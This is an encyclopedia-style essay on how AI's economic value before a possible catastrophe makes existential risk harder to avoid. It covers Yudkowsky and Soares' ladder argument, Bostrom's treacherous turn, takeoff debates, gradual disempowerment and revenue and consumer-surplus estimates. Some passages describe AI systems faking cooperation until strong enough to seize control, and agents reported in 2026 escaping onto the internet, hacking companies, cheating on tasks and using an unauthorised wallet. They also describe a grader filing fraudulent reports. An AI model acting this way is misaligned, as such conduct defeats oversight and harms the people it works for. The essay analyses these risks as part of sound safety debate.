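# The economic value of AI before a catastrophic transition, and the trade-off with existential risk

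## The argument and its terms

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Some researchers who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries such a risk also expect AI to stay useful, profitable and mostly safe until very shortly before the catastrophe. If they are right, the economic value of AI makes the danger harder to avoid. Each more capable system earns money for its makers and helps its users, nobody can tell which system will cause the catastrophe, and stopping means giving up larger gains each time. AI researchers, economists and philosophers who have studied the problem disagree about the size of the gains, the likelihood of the catastrophe, and how to weigh the gains against the risk.

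### The bombs and the ladder

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. He made the argument through an analogy in 2023, when a podcast listener likened the fear of AI to earlier fears of nuclear war, which had not come true. Yudkowsky replied that people could foresee what a full nuclear exchange would do, and that nobody stood to make money by starting one.

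Yudkowsky then supposed instead that people could make nuclear weapons out of a billion pounds of laundry detergent, and that these bombs produced gold until somebody built one too large, which set fire to the atmosphere and killed everyone. In this scenario, nobody can calculate how large is too large, and the private laboratories collecting the gold do not want to hear about the danger to the atmosphere. If someone could calculate the fatal size, the laboratories could stop just below it. Without that calculation, they learn from a long run of safe and profitable bombs only that the fatal size is larger than the largest bomb so far.

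In the interview that prompted those questions, Yudkowsky was already worried about the money going into AI. He predicts in the *Full Transcript* that some of these "vast quantities of money" will "end up actually accomplishing something".

The idea reappears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In the passage, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, competing AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung except the top one brings five times as much money as the rung below: 10 billion dollars, then 50 billion, 250 billion and 1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and everybody dies, but nobody knows where the top is. A reviewer for The Times, quoted on Penguin's page for the book, hoped that Yudkowsky and Soares were mad, "because I can't see a way we get off that ladder".

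The climbers, unlike the bomb-makers, are explicitly in a race, so if one company stops, a rival may take the next rung. If each figure is a separate payment, every new rung pays at least four times as much as all the lower rungs together (1.25 trillion dollars against 310 billion, for instance), so a company that cared only about money would have more to give up at each rung than at the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are not sure the next rung is the last one; it may bring fame and riches to whoever gets there first. They object to the habit of climbing, because anyone who cannot stop while still uncertain will eventually reach the top.

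### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* defines it more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Estimates of how close it is vary a good deal. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI's own contribution to AI research will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029.

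An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern system by automatically and repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims line by line. The resulting aims need only be compatible with good scores in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured organisms that survive and reproduce but, in a Lawfare review's retelling, produced humans who crave ice cream and Doritos. A misaligned system need not be malicious to cause harm. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy because they want the land, even though they wish orangutans no harm.

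Misalignment need not be catastrophic either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring and summer of 2026, coordinated to cheat on their tasks, and in July began hacking other companies. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, but it did not cause a catastrophe.

The danger threshold is the level of capability past which a misaligned AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A system with the intended aims could cross it harmlessly. A catastrophic transition happens only when a misaligned system crosses the threshold and irreversible harm follows. The threshold doesn't have to coincide with superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine about as clever as a "moderately genius human" might be enough, because it could copy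 itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work around the clock.

The threshold may not be a sharp line. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually rather than at a single moment. Mowshowitz still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome in practice, and lists it separately from the point at which AI systems are visibly in charge. This implies that people could pass the point of no return without noticing.

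Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether customers use it or only the company that made it. A company that keeps its strongest model from the public but uses it to work on the next model has therefore deployed it. Christiano argues in the interview with Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that would leave humans very little chance of controlling it.

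Finally, an external cost is harm that falls on people other than those who decide and profit. Factory smoke is the textbook case.

### The five claims

Without bombs or ladders, the argument comes to this:

1. The value of AI rises with its capability.
2. The worst danger lies past a threshold of capability.
3. Nobody knows where that threshold is.
4. Those who decide whether to go on receive much of the gain and bear little of the loss.
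5. Caution therefore gets harder to sustain as the threshold comes nearer.

MIRI's researchers argue that companies cannot keep the valuable part of AI and leave out the dangerous part, because both depend on the same abilities. To carry out a long project, a system has to plan, foresee obstacles and keep going when something blocks its way, and customers will pay for those abilities. A misaligned system would be just as persistent when people tried to correct it or switch it off. MIRI also contends that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence do not appear at lower, safer levels of capability, so developers would first encounter them when a mistake is already fatal.

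In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler notes that nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares add that testing could fail to reveal it, because nobody knows when an AI system will first have reason to appear less capable than it is. Transformer reports that they want an international authority to monitor any cluster of chips larger than eight of the best from 2024. They set the limit this low because they don't know how many chips it would take to end the world.

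A danger that lies past an unseen threshold is also hard to test. Yudkowsky called the danger a falsifiable hypothesis in 2023, and remarked that if nobody falsifies it, everyone is dead. Safe experience with weaker systems is evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that those systems resemble later ones, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about how close that resemblance is.

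Extinction would kill the developers as well, but a chief executive who took the fatal step would lose one life among some eight billion, while the income and fame from each successful step go to a small number of companies and their investors. So a gamble can look acceptable to the person taking it and terrible to everybody else, even when they agree on the odds. This can happen even if the developers understand the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest in September 2026, wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, a remark that The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) treated with some levity.

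The last claim is a prediction about behaviour. A reviewer for The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, wrote that nobody is going to "write off that much shareholder value", even with humanity's survival in question. Greed is only part of the explanation. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, reviews the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for why developers press on, such as the rewards on offer and the optimism normal in a young science, and adds a few of its own. One is sunk cost, the tendency to stay with a venture because of what one has already put into it. Another is that people can picture losing a job or a lead more easily than a takeover by a machine that does not yet exist.

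### How the case differs from pollution

Pollution also enriches some people at the expense of others, and governments have dealt with it many times. A factory's smoke harms its neighbours a little at low output and more at high output. Officials can measure the damage, set a tax or a limit, and see whether the air improves. They will often act late and set the wrong level, but they can change it the following year. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves count the response to the thinning ozone layer among humanity's successes, as AI Frontiers notes.

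The five claims describe a harm that does not grow in proportion to AI use. Misaligned systems cause damage that people can repair until they cross the threshold, when a single system may be enough to cause human extinction. A tax based on the damage so far would therefore be close to its lowest sensible level just before the catastrophe, when AI was most valuable, and could not be raised afterwards.

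The contrast is less clear in practice. Warnings do not guarantee a response. In the book's own example, leaded gasoline, companies kept adding lead long after there were clear signs of harm, though these fell short of definitive proof. AI also causes plenty of ordinary harm, such as deepfakes, that is much like smoke in that it grows with use and governments can respond after the fact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, rejects the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on whether developers solve alignment. It calls for preparation across a wider range of challenges, most of which the five claims do not cover.

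### What kind of claims these are, and who disputes them

Whether value rises with capability is an empirical question that data on sales, wages and prices can help answer. Whether a danger threshold exists is also an empirical question, but the evidence has to come from systems that have not crossed it. The claim that nobody knows where the threshold lies is about the current state of science, and a good enough discovery could make it false.

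The division of gains and losses is a matter of incentives. These depend on ownership and law, and a government could change them by making developers liable for more of the harm or by taking the decision away from them. The prediction that caution will weaken also depends on incentives, but anyone can check it against what companies and governments have done so far.

How large a loss extinction would be depends partly on values. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, the loss is the rest of those people's lives. Someone who also counts the generations that would otherwise have followed will judge the loss to be vastly larger. What to do about the argument also depends on values, because none of the five claims is a recommendation. A person could accept all five and still want to continue developing AI if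 the benefits looked large enough and the danger small enough. Economists have built models of that comparison.

The claims also include no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if the laboratories press ahead as fast as they can. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a figure under 25% and calls it a boring, moderate position.

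Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI accept the whole argument. The moderates Alexander speaks for in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubt that the threshold will stay hidden or that caution will weaken. They expect that as the danger gets closer, people will see it more clearly and the public will be more willing to support action. Others dispute the catastrophe itself. Transformer's reviewer agrees that the climbing must stop at some point but sees no good reason why a superintelligence with different goals would have to exterminate people. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* also lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the critiques of the book.

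## Why useful behaviour may not warn of danger

The moderates expect people to see the danger more clearly as it comes closer. They will be wrong if a misaligned system does useful, profitable work for as long as it is too weak to do anything else. That could happen in several ways, some of which involve no deception.

### Why a system with the wrong aims would still do its job

Customers pay for the same planning and persistence that would make a misaligned system hard to stop. Research and persuasion skills are as useful to a company as to anyone trying to seize control of one. MIRI's researchers write that behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one context would look like "good hustle" in another, and that a model has no dedicated "badness" circuits for engineers to watch. Customers get a better product when these skills improve, whatever the system's aims.

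A misaligned system's aims show in its behaviour only when something other than cooperating would serve them better. According to *Treacherous Turn*, a short explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, a weak agent does well by trading and cooperating because it can't yet take what it wants by force or stop its operators from shutting it down. For example, if a misaligned system would gain 1,000 times as much from successfully seizing control as from continuing to cooperate, and nothing from a failed attempt, it would do better to cooperate until its chance of success passed one in a thousand. It would work as diligently as a system with the intended aims when its chance was one in two thousand, but would try to seize control when its chance was one in five hundred, even if its abilities had grown smoothly in between.

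The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring. A system that acts as soon as the odds justify it would fail about 999 times out of 1,000, and the failure would be hard to miss. The system would have to wait for better odds to avoid giving that warning, and waiting makes little sense if its developers are about to retrain or replace it.

Developers fix the faults they notice. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. Sheahan accepts that some failures will appear only in real use, no matter how much testing is done beforehand. The method finds these failures sooner, but it depends on users reacting, so it is likely to miss faults that please users or that nobody notices.

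MIRI argues that corrections of this sort change a model's surface behaviour without deeply instilling the goals its developers want. Training a model not to show dangerous-looking thoughts may also make those thoughts harder to find. Complaints would fall whether the training had changed the model's aims or only its outward behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, adds that people have become numb to misalignment, expecting it and responding only where it gets in the way of a planned deployment.

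### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which AI spreads through ordinary work. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the machines' errors of judgement. Smarter systems make fewer of these errors, so people reasonably conclude that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." By then whole industries and many scientific careers depend on AI, and the people who predicted disaster have a long record of false alarms. Researchers test a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. They find its behaviour more reassuring as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out.

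In a treacherous turn, as Bostrom defines it, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike "without warning or provocation" and remake the world according to its own values. At that point, greater intelligence makes the system more dangerous instead of safer. The earlier safety measurements were correct, but they came from systems that had nothing to gain from treachery, and people then relied on them to judge a system that does.

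Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn only as a story about an AI that behaves well in order to survive, which is how it is usually retold. A system might not care whether it survived if it expected the programmers to give its successor similar goals. It could then malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next system more.

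A system can also become dangerous without having planned to. Suppose its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in the intended way, by giving helpful answers, being delightful company and making money. It gets better at these things until it is intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Until then, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because the system is not hiding anything.

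Bostrom's argument shows that a long record of safe and profitable service can end in disaster, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. That depends on how likely training is to leave a system with the wrong aims, and how likely such a system is to become strong enough to act on them before people find out.

### Testing before, relying after

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the same pattern as an engineering problem. They consider the gap "between before and after" the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Before the gap, an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After it, a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, yet those ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this passage to attack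 it.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why the usual training methods don't avoid this problem. Developers let a system act, score the result and adjust the system. They can't do this with behaviour that kills them, so they have to train the system while it is too weak to do harm even if misaligned, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks the problem can be solved. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, they would need many attempts, but a fatal failure would prevent them from trying again.

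Good behaviour might not carry over to a more capable system, because that system has more options. Faults that developers have patched may return, and new ones may appear. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If this problem arises about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of them will first appear in systems that already deceive their developers. Developers can try to provoke the later problems early, in weak models, and Yudkowsky agrees that this would help. But they would have to foresee every dangerous problem and reproduce it closely enough for the laboratory solution to work on the real one.

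In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare treating an AI's useful behaviour as evidence that later AI will be safe with expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus (2025) reports the comparison in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objects that they never make clear why the break between earlier and later AI should be so sharp. If abilities rise in small steps, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

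Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make the same objection. They point out that nobody can simply switch Microsoft off, yet it could not take over the world, and that AI systems will also pass through that middle ground. If people engineered each generation of children to be cleverer than the last, the final generation might be able to defeat everybody else, but people would have had many earlier generations in which to notice and correct problems.

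Even if development proceeds in small steps, one of them must be the first to produce a system that could win. But the smaller the steps, the more that system will resemble the one before it, and the more informative earlier tests will be.

### An abrupt end or a gradual change

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in a 2021 written exchange on how AI would "take off", meaning how it would go from modest to overwhelming abilities. The test Christiano had proposed in a 2018 essay was whether world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year.

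Christiano argues that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have AI that is merely very powerful, and this would already transform the economy. Developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily, as other technologies' has. The most dangerous systems would then arrive when AI was already causing upheaval. On this view, people should also see smaller failures first, from systems able to do serious damage but not to cause an existential catastrophe. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though he notes that it means AI affects the world sooner.

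Yudkowsky instead expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". One reason is that output responds slowly to invention. Yudkowsky remarks that people can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time on bureaucracy, so a machine that designed one in an hour would change little. Another reason is that a technology can come close to success with almost no effect. Only the second version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods.

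Useful behaviour may be an especially poor guide to danger when AI systems can conceal what they do. A system that can hide 95% of its activity still has reason to do nothing suspicious. One that can hide everything, and so can act, might follow only a couple of hours later.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret human evolution differently. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano answers that chimpanzees are a poor guide to AI because evolution did not select for usefulness, whereas people are trying to make AI useful. Yudkowsky's point is about which designs are possible. He argues that if a few genes can turn an ape into something that builds nuclear plants, a modest change to an AI system might have a comparably large effect.

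The disagreement also affects how much AI might be worth before the threshold. If Christiano is right, those years could bring the fastest growth in history, which would make stopping very expensive but would also give people vivid evidence of what AI could do. If Yudkowsky is right, AI companies might get rich while the national accounts showed nothing unusual. Even a vivid warning might not be enough. Yudkowsky points to Covid, when governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. Kraus thinks the assumption that people will respond badly to shocks is too sweeping, and lists job losses, deepfake scams and autonomous weapons among the disruptions that might alarm them in time.

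Events since 2021 have not settled the dispute, partly because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected the near future to follow existing trends. They differed on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano's first answer was under 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's readiness to expect jumps in ability, but it is one forecast, and the dispute is mainly about jumps in impact.

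### Losing control without a threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden attack or a clear point of danger. Its argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, quit, emigrate or refuse to fight, which gives them influence that does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

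AI weakens human influence by being useful. It is sensible for a company to replace its staff with a cheaper and better system, or for a ministry to let AI draft its rules, and those that hold back lose ground to competitors. As the economy comes to depend less on human labour, the people and organisations that control AI gain more political power, which they can use to remove the remaining obstacles to its adoption. Human preferences might eventually have little effect on how the world runs, with no practical way to restore their influence.

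This would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its future, but it would not involve the catastrophic transition that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It could happen even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked. Good behaviour would then add to the danger as well as fail to warn of it, because people would hand over work faster to systems that behaved better.

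The weak point of this argument is the assumption that people would let themselves lose power. They would still have votes and property for much of the process, and could use capable, loyal AI advisers to see where things were heading. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough when each company and country does better by continuing than by stopping alone. Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and are often less responsive to their wishes, but they still need people to run and guard the state.

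### What the systems of 2026 have done

OpenAI's agents provided a good deal of evidence in 2026 beyond the July hacking that Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. In one, a model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make an unauthorised payment. Its reasoning was that it could use the wallet because the details were public and, when it later reconsidered the ethics, that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models had written down doubts about whether they should be doing this.

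Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes an earlier batch of incidents, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

These look like the smaller, earlier failures that Christiano's view predicts. The agents were clumsy, they left a record of their reasoning, and nobody died. The two cases also don't suggest a treacherous turn in the strategic sense, since both models were trying too hard to finish a task people had given them.

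The speed of discovery is less encouraging. All four cases in October's batch happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

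The hospital case also shows how repairs can go wrong. An AI grader marked some of the agent's responses wrong and others right. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, believes something similar lay behind the July hack, because a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. Such training would reduce the cheating that graders detect and increase the cheating they miss, so recorded behaviour could improve while actual behaviour got worse. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

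Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with its models, but they remained.

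Developers can nevertheless make models behave better. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable and more compliant with users' instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They attribute this to OpenAI releasing its models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in later versions, rather than to any great discovery about alignment.

Over those years, the more capable models were also more compliant, the trend that reassures everybody in Bostrom's story. Growing compliance can't show whether the models' aims have improved or only their conduct. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this difficulty among the limits of its own assessment.

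In its Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

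This is the most telling of the 2026 findings, because limited capability protects people only until models reach the threshold, and companies are spending heavily to make models more capable. Anthropic's own argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but the company concedes that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at AI's ability to speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such research skill is among the most valuable things a laboratory can get from its models, and it also helps bring the next threshold closer.

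Evidence for gradual disempowerment is thinner, but oversight is one place to look for it. Laboratories use AI to grade AI, and in OpenAI's most recent case, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment of Claude models. People still make the decisions at both companies, but with help from the systems they are supposed to be checking.

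### Whether the threshold story has any evidence behind it

Barnett and colleagues argue that none of this supports Yudkowsky and Soares, whose central chapter on misalignment, they say, contains "effectively zero empirical research". They object that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting it anyway to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison the staff. Such a plot is logically possible, but they think nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

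The comparison is good up to a point. People trust the colleague because they have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned them and did not, but nobody has similar experience of AI systems that could have taken over. Defenders of the book add that the charge applies equally to its critics. The belief that good behaviour will last beyond the threshold is also untested, and it predicts the same conduct from weak systems as the opposite belief.

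In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky also made a prediction about weaker systems. He expected that some "little AI" would partly grasp its situation and avoid doing things its operators would detect as bad, and that the operators would mostly be pleased. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, now lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.

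That is only modest support, because people who don't believe in a treacherous turn can also expect machines to cheat. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy between training and evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds very little of what the brain will learn, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a model directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will probably come to think so too. They say that even the blackmail, flattery and antisemitism that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien drives are recognisably human.

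They have a point about the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest, given what people have done with unchecked power. The comparison with upbringing depends on the teacher rewarding the right things. Developers can adjust every parameter, but they use a score to decide how, and the score may be wrong. If Bengio is right about the July hack, OpenAI's training rewarded its agents for cheating without getting caught, and they learned to do it.

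## What AI is worth now and who gains

People would lose something if they stopped using or improving today's AI systems, whatever goals those systems may have. Estimates of that loss range from below zero to more than a trillion dollars, largely because they measure different things. Revenue is what customers pay the developers, and profit is what is left after the developers' costs. Consumer surplus is the benefit users get beyond the price they pay. Expected future value is what people think AI will earn or produce later, including AI that hasn't been built yet.

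### Revenue and profit

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its IPO prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of it came from customers who pay for the amount of data the models process (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). At that rate, the two companies together would collect about $108 billion a year.

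OpenAI's numbers require more caution because the company has not yet filed a prospectus. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Both companies made operating losses that quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million, though it would have made roughly $2.5 billion without stock-based pay and a charge for matching its employees' donations. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion and expects to use up $45 billion in cash over the year, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

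Existing models can earn more than they cost to run despite these losses, because training new models is a separate expense. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that the US AI sector had perhaps $100 billion in revenue from AI services in 2025, which easily covered the direct cost of running the models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball explains that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Developers therefore need another model soon, even if customers still find the last one useful.

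### What users would want in return for giving it up

Most people pay little or nothing for AI, so revenue leaves out much of its value to them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a given sum. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access, which was $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

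Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

The average is a poor guide to the typical user. In March, half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation caps the value of each person's access at $500, so the total may be too low. But the offers were hypothetical, and respondents imagined giving up AI while others kept it. A student might want more compensation if all their classmates kept AI than if the whole class lost it.

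Even so, the $116 billion surplus for 2025 is about eight times an estimate of what consumers worldwide paid the main developers that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this fits the economist William Nordhaus's older finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technologies in the second half of the twentieth century.

They also found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more than people who used one. Most users would probably lose little if any single chatbot disappeared, as long as they could switch to another.

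### What investors and forecasters expect

Investors value Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, roughly 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Dina cites a Financial Times report in which two investors said OpenAI might have to accept a lower valuation when it sells shares to the public. A company's market value is a forecast of what its shareholders will receive, so it leaves out most of the benefit to users and any harm to outsiders that the company won't have to pay for.

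Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy are also unsettled. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects predictions that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade, so any single figure for AI's future value is disputed.

### Useful work and smaller results

The best evidence that AI is becoming more useful comes from tests on real or realistic work. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client would still have to work out which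 projects fell short, and nearly six in ten did.

Microsoft published a study in Science in October 2026 that compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The system's advantage may be smaller in a clinic, where patients sometimes forget symptoms or skip tests.

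Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day to evacuate a coast can be very valuable even if it adds little to anyone's revenue. The model is specialised, so a halt to stronger general-purpose models need not affect it.

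Later steps seem to hold up much of the work that AI speeds up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find somebody who wants it.

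McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Profits may understate AI's value, though. If every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition may pass the savings on to customers and leave profits unchanged. In Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok similarly argues that competition among AI developers has driven prices for end users down towards zero, and that AI's value comes from how people use it. But price competition can't explain why programmers who write much more code release only slightly more software.

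National statistics are ambiguous as well. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by the World Economic Forum (2026), suggests that generative AI saves workers about 1.6% of working hours, though some may not spend the saved time working. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the first signs of AI had appeared in the aggregate data after a large upward revision. By the third quarter, however, annual growth in US output per hour was 2.1%, at the low end of its range for the past two years, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

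### Who gains and who may lose

Users and customers have probably gained more from AI so far than its developers have. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which its customers kept. Among consumers, the gains go mainly to people who use AI often, and income makes little difference.

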